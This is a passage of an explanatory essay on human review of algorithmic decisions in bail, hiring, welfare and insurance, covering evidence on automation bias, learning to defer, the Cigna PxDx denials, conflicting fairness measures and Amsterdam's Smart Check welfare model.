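| Recruiter looked at the list: people contacted from it | 0.79 |
| Recruiter looked at the list: everyone contacted | 0.85 |
| Recruiter skipped the list: everyone contacted | 0.81 |

The first three rows cover the same vacancies, so they show fairly clearly that recruiters reduced the gap. The last row is harder to interpret because recruiters chose which lists to skip, often based on the industry and how difficult the job seemed. Kaya, who works for Jobindex, and Bogers conclude that people and AI together were fairer than either alone, but that result may only reflect differences between the vacancies. Their measure also compares women and men across all available CVs, not only those with the right qualifications for each job.

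It is unclear how the recruiters made the improvement. Jobindex hides names, photos and gender from them, so they can't have been counting women. They may have cared about different parts of a CV than the model did. They also had more freedom than most reviewers. Much of the improvement came from candidates they found by searching, and a reviewer who can only approve or reject a recommendation can't search for other candidates.

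In other places the only figure available is how often staff agree with the system. Staff in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to predict whether prisoners will reoffend. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* reports that they agree with it 96.8% of the time, although only 18% of its positive predictions are correct. Judges in Kentucky, by contrast, often didn't follow the recommendations they were given. A 2011 law made them consult a risk score before every decision on pretrial release. The score recommended immediate release without bail money for 90% of defendants, but Green and Chen recount that the actual rate rose only slightly, to 35%, and then fell back towards its old level.

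Neither figure shows whether the staff were right. In the invented benefits office, 450 of the 1,250 flags are wrong, so a perfect caseworker would override 36% of them. A caseworker who overrode 36% at random would have the same override rate, but would release only 162 of the 450 eligible claims, along with 288 of the 800 ineligible ones. The system alone makes 650 errors, counting the 200 ineligible claims it misses. Her random overrides would raise the total to 776.

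### Why results differ between experiments and workplaces

Access to information that the model lacked is probably the main reason for the difference. The students in Switzerland had only the information the model used, so they had little to correct it with. The screeners in Allegheny County knew things that the score left out, and the better bail judges seem to have used such knowledge too. The cleaner's caseworker can see that one month's income was really three months' wages if she has the payslips. With only the score and the claim form, she is in much the same position as the students.

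But extra information can mislead. A judge who meets a defendant learns things the algorithm has no data on, such as how the defendant behaves in court, and may give them too much weight. That would help explain why most judges did worse than the algorithm even though all of them had more information.

Higher stakes also have mixed effects. Participants in experiments typically risk a few euros, whereas a screener who ignores a real warning may leave a child in danger. That is a strong reason to read the file carefully, but it can also be a reason to follow the official score, because a mistake that agrees with the score is easier to defend than one that contradicts it. The JRC's interviewees did not want to challenge their employers' guidelines, and they might well be even more cautious at work than they were in the experiment.

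The studies also differ in how experienced the reviewers are, since many experiments use students or online workers who have just learned the task. In Denmark, where recruiters looked at the recommendations, the gap between women and men narrowed over the 27 months, and Kaya and Bogers suggest that the recruiters were learning the system's strengths and weaknesses. But bail judges are experienced too. Kaya and Bogers also cite an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when they had high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped making an effort. Many reviewers never find out when they were wrong, which makes their experience less useful.

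Researchers often can't tell whether a reviewer has corrected an error, because decisions affect which outcomes anyone sees. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody learns whether that person would have committed a crime. Comparing only the cases with known outcomes can therefore make a reviewer look better or worse than she is. Experiments avoid this by using cases whose outcomes the researchers already know, but this limits which people they can include. Green and Chen, for instance, could use only defendants whom a judge had already released.

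Angelova, Dobbie and Yang estimated what detained defendants would have done if released, using the fact that cases reach judges more or less at random. Strict and lenient judges therefore see similar defendants on average, and the behavior of those whom only the lenient judges release gives an idea of what the strict judges' detainees would have done. This requires some extrapolation, since even the most lenient judge detains some people, but it is still stronger evidence about real decisions than an override rate. Because the evidence comes from judges doing their actual jobs, the poor results for most of them are hard to dismiss as an effect of the laboratory.

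### Does human oversight legitimise bad systems?

The best-known case against relying on human reviewers is *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) by Ben Green, who ran the bail experiment with Chen. Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. He argues that people cannot do what these policies ask, and that the policies make things worse by giving agencies a reason to adopt faulty or controversial systems that the public might otherwise reject. An agency can answer complaints about the software by saying that a person makes the final decision, and can blame that person when something goes wrong. Green would instead require agencies to justify a system, and show that the proposed oversight works, before using it.

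*AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, published by Brookings and written by the researchers behind the American hiring experiment, comes to a similar view. They argue that rules that call for a human in the loop in high-stakes decisions fall short, because people can't adequately identify and correct the biases that AI passes on to them.

The best reply is that Green holds reviewers to the wrong standard. A reviewer is worth having if she catches enough serious errors to make up for the good recommendations she spoils, even if she is no better than the system on average. Some screeners in Allegheny County did catch errors under ordinary working conditions. Corrêa and colleagues also defend oversight as a way to reduce bias and error, but find that the EU's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems, only partly puts the aims of oversight into practice.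 If they are right, some of the failures Green describes may come from badly designed oversight rather than a fixed human inability.

The evidence supports Green most strongly on bias. Professionals in the JRC study followed a model they knew could discriminate just as readily as they followed a fair one, and the American participants reproduced moderate bias almost exactly. The main exception is the Danish recruiters, who could look for candidates outside the system's list. Green is also largely right about statistical forecasts when the reviewer has no information beyond the model's. He goes too far if he means that people can't catch errors at all. A reviewer with independent knowledge of a case can notice that an output makes no sense, for example when a software fault produces a wrong score, which better statistics would not have prevented.

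There is less evidence that oversight legitimises bad systems, since an experiment can't easily show what a government would have done without a reviewer to cite as a safeguard. Sele and Chugunova offer some indirect support. Their participants chose the model over another person in 66% of cases when they had to accept its prediction, and 7 percentage points more often when they could change it. They also felt more confident in their final predictions, which were slightly less accurate. If officials react the same way, adding a reviewer could make an agency more willing to adopt a system without improving its decisions. The reply to Green is therefore strongest for agencies that have checked which errors their reviewers correct and which they introduce. An agency can't answer him if it knows only how often its staff agree with the system.

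## What would make human review effective?

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) count oversight as effective if and only if the reviewer has the means to prevent harm (causal power), knows that she should use them (epistemic access), is in a fit state to act (self-control) and wants to (fitting intentions), each to a degree that suits the risks of the job. These conditions are a good guide to why review fails, but they can't predict how many errors a reviewer will catch, because they come from philosophical accounts of moral responsibility, not from experiments.

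### How each condition fails in practice

Causal power means that the reviewer can change the outcome, for example by overriding a decision or stopping the system. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Advisers at Poland's job centres had something close to a pseudo-option between 2014 and 2019. Software sorted unemployed people into three categories that determined how much help they got, and advisers had the authority to change the category. But the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or banned changes because they feared scrutiny from above. In May 2026 the EDPS followed its report with a self-assessment list for EU institutions, the *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)*. Its items include writing the power to override into the job description and letting staff halt the whole system without risking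 reprisals.

Epistemic access means knowing enough about the case to see the risk and what would avert it. The cleaner's caseworker lacks it if she has a score but no payslips. An explanation of the score may not help and can make things worse. The EDPS describes a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressant treatments for patients described on paper. They chose less accurately when they saw a wrong recommendation with a limited but easily understood explanation. An explanation that the cleaner's income was too high would be accurate, but it wouldn't reveal the back pay.

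A person has self-control, in this sense, if she can decide on a course of action and carry it through, which includes staying attentive. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while the safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. Investigators found that the distraction kept her from acting in time, and that Uber had done too little to make sure she watched the road. Sterz and colleagues warn that oversight will fail if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, a 2025 study based on workshops, recommends giving overseers stimulating tasks and autonomy. The EDPS checklist adds limiting the workload per shift and rotating overseers between tasks.

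Reviewers have fitting intentions when they want to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone affected. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff could in theory override the automated debt notices, but their performance targets put the number of notices ahead of accuracy. Measures meant to make staff careful can also undermine fitting intentions. Sterz and colleagues point out that a reviewer who must file a report after every override may let a doubtful decision stand because she can't think of a good enough explanation.

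### The cost of reading the files

Suppose the benefits office asks its caseworkers to review all 1,250 flags before it stops any payments. At 12 minutes per flag, the review takes 250 hours, or about seven weeks of full-time work for one person, compared with about 10 hours at 30 seconds per flag. Thirty seconds is barely enough to read the score and the claimant's name, but a manager under pressure to save money will be tempted to choose the shorter review.

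Caseworkers can still miss many wrong flags when they have twelve minutes per case. If they clear 150 of the 450 wrong flags, 300 people are still wrongly refused, and the office has spent 100 minutes of staff time for each person it cleared. That seems worthwhile when the alternative is that someone can't pay her rent, provided the caseworkers don't also release many ineligible claims. Requesting payslips from everyone flagged would probably clear more wrongly flagged people than having caseworkers spend longer on the same incomplete files.

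The EDPS checklist is stricter. The EDPS says that if a system needs frequent human intervention to avoid harm, nobody should deploy it until its designers have dealt with the risk. The office's system would fail this test if it were used to stop payments, because 36% of its flags are wrong. It might still be acceptable for deciding whom to ask for more documents.

### 1.2 seconds per claim at Cigna

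In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that, according to internal records, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of review in total, compared with 60,000 hours if they had spent 12 minutes on each request.

Cigna's PxDx software compared the diagnosis on each bill with a list of diagnoses for which the company considered the test or procedure necessary. Former employees said that when the diagnosis wasn't on the list, a doctor signed the denial without opening the patient's file. One former doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign 50. Cigna also sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had handled.

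Cigna replied that the story was full of errors. It said PxDx covered only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, automatically paid 94% of the claims it checked, and never denied anyone care, because the check came after treatment. A doctor whose claim failed could resubmit it with a corrected code. Cigna also said the software only matched codes and used no algorithms or AI.

The last point makes little difference to a patient, since fixed rules can refuse a claim just as a statistical model can. The 94% figure is also not relevant to the complaint, which was about the claims Cigna refused. Cigna's best defence is that matching codes takes no medical judgement, so a careful review would waste a doctor's time. This is reasonable when someone has typed the wrong code, but less so for patients like Nick van Terheyden, whose $350 vitamin D test Cigna refused to cover as not medically necessary.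 The test had confirmed a deficiency. Cigna upheld the refusal on appeal, and seven months after the test an independent doctor finally read his record and found the test justified.

Another Cigna doctor, Debby Day, reviewed requests to approve treatment in advance, a separate process from PxDx. She says she was told to work faster while she was catching mistakes in files (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024, *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her*). In one case, a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient instead of the baby, who needed an epilepsy evaluation. Day had the power and knowledge to correct this, but by her account her employer cared more about speed.

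Patients sued Cigna over PxDx in 2023. Their health plans promised that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it had kept this promise because its doctors used the software. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading in March 2025, saying it would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button", as Courthouse News reported in *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). He let part of the case continue, having found only that the patients had a plausible claim. He also found, in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), that PxDx had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs. Cigna denied in its formal answer that May that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims had broken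 federal benefits law. Two named plaintiffs remained by August 2026, and the two sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) that written arguments on whether the case can proceed as a class action run until March 2027.

### Sending only some cases to a person

An office that can't spend 12 minutes on every file can choose which files get that time. Computer scientists call one way of doing this learning to defer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, Mozannar and Sontag (2020) train one model to predict the answer and another to assign each case to the system or a person.

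The office first estimates the system's expected loss on a case, which is the chance that it is wrong multiplied by the harm of that error. It then estimates the same figure for a person, using past decisions on similar cases. The person may well do better, because, as *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) points out, she may know things that the model doesn't. Finally, the office adds the cost of her time. According to the rule in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026), the case should go to a person when

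expected loss of the system > expected loss of the person + cost of review.

For example, suppose a wrong decision of either kind counts as a loss of 1 and a review as a loss of 0.1. If caseworkers with payslips get 15% of cases wrong, the expected loss from sending them a claim is 0.15 + 0.1 = 0.25. If the model estimates a 60% chance that a claim is ineligible, stopping the payment would be wrong 40% of the time, for an expected loss of 0.4. This is more than 0.25, so the claim goes to a caseworker. At 95%, the expected loss is only 0.05, so the system decides without review.

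The rule's weakness is that the office usually has only the model's estimate of the expected loss, not the true figure. Suppose the model gives the cleaner's claim a 95% chance of being ineligible because her income that month was so high, but half of all claimants with a similar lump sum are eligible. The true expected loss is 0.5, twice the level that would justify a review. But the rule uses the model's estimate of 0.05, so her file never reaches a caseworker, and neither do other cases where the model is confident but wrong.

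Training the second model on past cases can reduce this problem, since it may learn that people do better than the system on claims with irregular wages. But this training needs records of both people's decisions and the correct answers, and *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) identifies the availability of such data as a main obstacle. The benefits office has only its investigators' decisions. If investigators misread back pay as income for a single month, as the system does, the system's errors will be recorded as correct.

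Sterz and colleagues describe a related method called conformal prediction. The system produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability, such as 95%. The system decides if the set has one answer, and a person chooses if it has several. This has made decisions more accurate for certain tasks. But the 95% is an average over all cases, so the system could still be wrong about most people with back pay if they make up a small share of cases.

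German banks already use a simpler form of selective referral. *The Human in the Loop in automated credit lending* (2025), from the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes a traffic-light system based mostly on fixed rules. Applicants rated green get the loan, those rated red are refused, and yellow cases go to a risk analyst. Front-desk staff, who meet the applicants, can't decide the green or red cases. One adviser recalled a couple on parental leave who he would never have thought could get a mortgage from the bank. He asked a caseworker, who told him to process the application manually. The couple benefited because their adviser thought to ask, but other applicants' advisers may not.

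A better design would use other triggers for human review besides the model's confidence. The EDPS suggests, for example, that a welfare system should alert a person when income records conflict with what the claimant declared. The office could also flag any sudden jump in income, which would catch the cleaner's claim whatever its score. Before stopping payments, it could send caseworkers a random sample of the system's high-confidence cases. This would protect only the claimants in the sample, but it would show the office how often those high-confidence results are wrong.

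### Evidence for other measures

Some experimental evidence supports asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the score. This is meant to prevent anchoring, in which the first number people see pulls their own estimate towards it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think about a case for some time before they decide seems to partly counter anchoring, although people then like the system less. Recording the first judgement also lets the office measure how far the score moves each reviewer. But reviewers have to read every file properly, which they can't do in 30 seconds a case, and the method gives them no information beyond what is in the file.

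Seeded test cases are files with a known answer that managers mix in with the real ones. Airport security does something similar by projecting fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage and telling screeners at once whether they caught them. The EDPS recommends this to keep people alert, but gives no figures for how well it works. It also cites research in which people who encountered system failures during training showed less automation bias. In the benefits office, errors are so common that alertness may not be the main problem. Seeded cases would be more useful there for measuring how many wrong flags each caseworker catches, though managers can only seed the kinds of error they already know about.

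Override rates are easy to collect, but on their own they don't show whether the staff were right. An external audit found that Spanish police followed VioGén, software that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95% of cases. Such a figure is more informative if the deployer knows roughly how many outputs are wrong. If the benefits caseworkers override only 2% of the 1,250 flags, they have cleared at most 25 of the 450 eligible people. Making the rate a target would still be a mistake, since staff could meet it by overriding outputs at random.

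The case for a second reviewer rests mostly on reasoning. The EDPS checklist asks for more than one person to oversee high-impact decisions independently. Suppose a second caseworker in the benefits office rereads the 1,100 flags left after the first has cleared 150. This takes 220 hours, and if she also catches a third of the wrong flags, she clears another 100 people. This assumes that the two caseworkers miss different things. If both have the same file without payslips, they may miss the same people, and the second review would clear very few more. Each may also take less care, expecting the other to catch mistakes.

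AI tools that check the first system have the least evidence behind them. Sterz and colleagues suggest that software could pick out the hiring assessments that are obviously fair, leaving people fewer to check, but they present this as an idea, not a tested method. If a tool safely confirmed 750 of the 1,250 flags, staff could spend the same 250 hours on the other 500, or half an hour on each. But a tool trained on the same records as the first system is likely to repeat its mistakes and confirm the cleaner's flag. A tool that reads payslips would be more promising because it would bring in new information. The office would still have to test it, ideally on the seeded cases it uses for its staff.

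### Nominal review and misplaced blame

Review is nominal when a person formally approves decisions but has no real influence on them. The EDPS uses the scholar Ben Wagner's term "quasi-automation" for people making decisions under the influence of a system's recommendations. Cigna's batches of denials were an extreme case, according to the former employees.

Wilson and colleagues trace part of the confusion to the word "loop". In robotics, a control loop carries information from sensors to a controller and instructions back to the machine, so a person in the loop steers the machine. But someone whose colleagues keep her "in the loop" is only given information and isn't expected to act on it. A deployer can therefore use the phrase for a person who is only kept informed, while the public imagines one who steers the system. Wilson and colleagues propose asking what effect the person has and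 what evidence there is for it. If the person has no evident effect, they call the arrangement likely humanwashing.

When such a system causes harm, the reviewer is easy to blame. Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. But a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human. The captain of the USS John S. McCain is arguably an example.

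The four conditions help decide how much blame a reviewer deserves. Sterz and colleagues hold that people are morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A caseworker who gets 30 seconds and no payslips has little epistemic access, so most of the responsibility for the cleaner's lost payments lies with the manager who set those terms. Reviewers seem to feel this too. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants who had a meaningful choice.

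Bad working conditions don't excuse every mistake an operator makes. Uber's safety driver had a dull job and poor support, but she could have put down her phone. Under the EDPS checklist, institutions should investigate the causes of each failure instead of looking for a scapegoat. Investigators may find that both the operator and her employer were at fault.

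## Can bias be corrected inside the system?

Before correcting a bias, an office must decide which difference between groups to remove. Three measures are common. Equal selection rates mean that the system flags the same share of each group. Equal error rates mean that it wrongly flags the same share of eligible people in each group and misses the same share of ineligible people. Equal predictive value means that flags are correct equally often in every group.

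A system can satisfy one of these and fail the others. Suppose the benefits office compares two groups of 1,000 claimants each. Half the claims in group A and a fifth of those in group B are ineligible. In each group, the system flags 80% of the ineligible claims, and 80% of the claims it flags are ineligible.

| Invented example | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ineligible claims | 500 | 200 |
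| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| Share of the group that the system flags | 50% | 20% |
| Share of flags that are right | 80% | 80% |
| Share of eligible people that the system flags | 20% | 5% |

A flag means the same thing in both groups, but an eligible person in group A is four times as likely to get one.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that such gaps follow from an identity that holds for any system that sorts people into two classes:

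FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR.

Here p is the group's base rate, the share of its claims that are ineligible. PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flags that are right, TPR (true positive rate) is the share of ineligible claims that the system flags, and FPR (false positive rate) is the share of eligible claims that it flags. Correct flags make up p × TPR of the group's claims. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV) / PPV wrong ones, and dividing the wrong flags by the eligible share, 1 − p, gives the FPR. With PPV and TPR both at 0.8, the FPR is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 5% for group B.

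So if base rates differ, an imperfect system with equal predictive value must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates, or both. The office could lower group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags correct, but the true positive rate would have to fall to 20%. It would then find 100 of the group's 500 ineligible claims instead of 400.

Chouldechova wrote about COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to get a high-risk rating as White defendants who did not. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of White defendants had reoffended within two years, so the score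 could not have passed both tests.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for scores that have not yet been turned into yes-or-no decisions. They considered three conditions. A score of 0.6 should mean a 60% chance of having the predicted property in each group, people who have the property should get the same average score in each group, and so should people who lack it. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates. The proof applies however the scores are produced, so replacing the model with caseworkers doesn't remove the conflict.

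### What the conflict leaves open

Greater accuracy can still narrow the gap. If the office's system improved until PPV and TPR were both 0.95, the false positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, and the gap between the groups would shrink from 15 percentage points to less than four. Elzayn and Goldin (2026) generalise this in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*. For a score that is calibrated over the whole population, they show that the weighted sum of three kinds of unfairness (one for calibration and one for each kind of error) equals the score's mean squared error multiplied by a measure of how differently the groups divide between the two outcomes. Greater accuracy therefore reduces the total, while a correction that leaves accuracy unchanged can only move unfairness from one measure to another. In their experiments, many corrections mostly did that. However, the total can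 also be small because two large imbalances in opposite directions cancel out.

A gap in false positive rates also doesn't prove unfair treatment by itself. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, argues against using equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness at all, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) points out that the rate depends strongly on who is in the group. If 500 more people with obviously eligible claims joined group A and the system flagged none of them, the group's rate would halve to 10%, although the same 100 people would still be wrongly flagged. This is a good reason to look at who is in each group when comparing the rates. But an eligible claimant can reasonably care about her chance of losing her payments by mistake, which predictive value doesn't measure.

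Another reply is that the base rates may be wrong. Chouldechova raises this about her own data, which record who was caught, not who reoffended. American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If they catch offenders from one group more often, the recorded base rates will differ more than the true ones. In the benefits office, suppose that investigators confirmed 400 flags in group A as correct, but 100 of those people were actually eligible. The records would still show that 80% of flags were right and that 20% of eligible people were flagged, when the true figures would be 60% and 33%.

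Mismeasured outcomes undermine both equal predictive value and equal error rates, because these measures depend on the recorded outcome. Equal selection rates don't, and *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) found that decision rules with equal selection rates were robust to biased outcome labels, though errors in the other data about people could disrupt all the rules it examined. However, equal selection rates ignore real differences between groups as well as false ones. An office that suspects its labels are biased would do better to have a sample of old files reinvestigated, since no formula can determine how much of the difference between groups is real.

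### Changing the data, the training or the output

The first place to intervene is the training data. In one common form of reweighting, the developer calculates how many people would fall into each combination of group and outcome if the two were unrelated, then divides that number by the actual count to get a weight. In the invented example, 700 of the 2,000 claims are ineligible, so each group would have 350 if group and outcome were unrelated. Group A has 500 and group B has 200, so their ineligible claims get weights of 350/500 = 0.7 and 350/200 = 1.75. Their eligible claims get weights of 1.3 and about 0.81. The model then learns from weighted data in which the two groups have the same base rate.

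Reweighting takes little computation, and the system can make decisions without data on anyone's group. But reweighting balances the data without directly controlling the errors, so the developer has to test whether the gap between groups closes. If the original difference between groups was real, the model will also become less accurate.

The second place is training itself, where a developer normally looks for the model with the smallest prediction error. A constraint changes what counts as the best model, for example by minimising

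prediction error + λ × gap between groups,

where the gap can be any of the three measures and λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce it. This acts on the chosen measure directly. However, an office that bought its model usually can't retrain it, and a gap that is small in the training data may be larger in new cases. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) finds that, when developers try to remove group information from the model's inputs, the cost in predictive power rises as the base rates move apart. It also proves that no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair, so passing several tests is not a guarantee.

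The third place to correct bias is the system's output. Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nathan Srebro set out the best-known method in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). The developer uses the finished score to calculate both error rates for each group at every possible threshold, then picks thresholds at which the rates match. If no pair of thresholds matches both rates, the system can choose at random between two thresholds for some people. A looser version, called equal opportunity, matches only one rate, which for a lender is the approval rate among people who would repay. In their example, based on American credit scores, equal opportunity kept 92.8% of the maximum profit, equal error rates 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%.

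Darapaneni and colleagues work through separate thresholds for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%. With a common threshold of 0.5, the false positive rates are 26.7% and 9.3%, and the system misses 28.2% of true cases in the first group and 52.6% in the second. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 makes the error rates nearly equal, but it raises that group's false positive rate to 26.9% and leaves nobody in the first group better off. By Chouldechova's identity, the share of the second group's flags that are correct also falls, from 68.5% to about 54%. Under the rule for harm ratios, the two thresholds imply that a missed case is about 2.3 times as bad as a wrong flag in the second group, but equally bad in the first.

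A developer can instead adjust the output to equalise predictive value across groups. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (2026) gives a method for this and shows how much it depends on accurate scores. If every score is within 5 percentage points of the true probability in its group, the gap in predictive value is at most 10 points.

Separate thresholds require the system to look up a person's group before deciding about her, which creates a legal problem that the other two methods mostly avoid. Since 1991, American employment law has banned different cut-off scores for different races or sexes on job-related tests. EU equality law also restricts decisions based directly on sex or ethnic origin, with limited room for positive action. Reweighting and constrained training use group data only during development, and the finished model can apply one rule to everybody. This makes them easier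 to defend, although someone who objects to any attention to race will object to them too.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Sometimes a developer can reduce a gap between groups with almost no loss of accuracy. Models that are about equally accurate overall can make their mistakes on different people, so a developer might train 200 versions with different inputs and settings, discard all that are clearly less accurate than the best one, and choose the version with the smallest gap. The developer then needs to test that version on new cases, because the smallest gap out of 200 will be partly luck. The search can't correct a wrong target, which was the fault in the hospital software, and it can't help much if every accurate model relies on the same facts.

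American law gives organisations a reason to search for less discriminatory alternatives. Under disparate impact doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately excludes a group, even if nobody intended it to. Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, describes the usual three steps. The worker shows a significant statistical disparity, the employer shows a legitimate business purpose, and the worker can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative existed.

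The federal government has been abandoning the disparate-impact doctrine. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible, and in January 2026 the housing department proposed to repeal its own rules (Orrick, 2026, *HUD moves to eliminate disparate impact rules under Fair Housing Act*). The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed the doctrine from its credit rules, effective 21 July (Cooley, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The National Urban League, a civil rights organisation, and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over that change on 29 October (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

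In employment, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded on 9 June that the hiring guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) are unconstitutional because they pressure employers into decisions based on race. In the office's view, disparate impact doctrine reaches only practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination, and an alternative counts only if it would serve the employer equally well. A model from the search described above could meet that last condition if it is exactly as accurate as the one in use, but might not if it is half a percentage point less accurate, even if it halves the gap. By October the EEOC had sent a proposal to withdraw the guidelines to the White House for review, as Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported.

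Disparate-impact doctrine survives outside the federal agencies. The Justice Department's opinion neither amends the Civil Rights Act nor ends private and state claims (National Law Review, 2026, *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution*). Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, hiring and housing (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). The Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike down New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices, which federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). That argument is strong against separate thresholds for each race but weaker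 against a search among models that don't use race. Even in that search, the developer has to look at racial outcomes to choose between the models.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for checking welfare applications, and the city's records show what happened to a bias correction after launch. The model, Smart Check, was meant to take over screening from staff, who checked applications for mistakes and passed doubtful ones to investigators. The city wanted fewer investigations, a higher share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Lighthouse Reports, the investigative newsroom that published *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, obtained the code and documents and designed tests that the city ran on its own data.

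The model used 15 facts about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and ethnic background. It flagged anyone who scored above 0.56 for investigation. A flag didn't stop a payment, but investigators could ask for bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. The training data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", whereas the existing process flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries. The city admitted that the labelling was open to subjective interpretation.

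Whether the first version was biased, and against whom, depended on the measure:

| Smart Check before correction | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrong flags as a share of all applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags as a share of those not worth investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |

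The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second row, since more of their flags were wrong, and harder on non-Dutch applicants by the other three. The city chose the third row, reasoning that a wrongful investigation is a burden and each group should carry an equal share of it. But the figures imply that about 53% of the Dutch applicants and 40% of the non-Dutch ones had nothing worth investigating. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each whole group, a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

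The city then tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were 30% more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly selected, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one. Overall, these disparities were worse than those in the existing process, where staff were more likely to investigate women wrongly than men and seemed slightly easier on non-Dutch applicants.

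Developers reweighted the training data by nationality. They gave Western applicants more weight and non-Western applicants less among cases that merited investigation, and did the reverse among the other cases. On the test data, almost the same share of each group was then wrongly flagged. But the gap between the groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew considerably, as Chouldechova's identity would suggest. The model also became more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, a gap that nobody had tried to correct. In its public register, the City of Amsterdam said the new model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics and was better than staff at picking cases.

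From June to August 2023 the model screened every incoming application, this time with real consequences. The bias came back in the opposite direction, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men. The number of investigations rose, but the share that found something barely changed from the old process. In late November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

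The model probably flagged too many applicants for investigation because half the cases in its training data were suspicious. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher threshold would have fixed this, but finds the reversal of the bias harder to explain. Some of the change may be due to chance, since the trial lasted only three months. Still, the city had good intentions, an unusually transparent model and a correction that passed its test, and it could not predict from these how the model would treat the next group of applicants.

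### Why a correction can fail after launch

Most organisations would find a reversal like Amsterdam's hard to detect, because they learn the outcome only for the people they select. A lender sees whether its borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have. If its model underrates some group, the lender has no evidence from the refused members that would correct the mistake. The benefits office has the opposite problem, because it never investigates the ineligible claims that the system missed.

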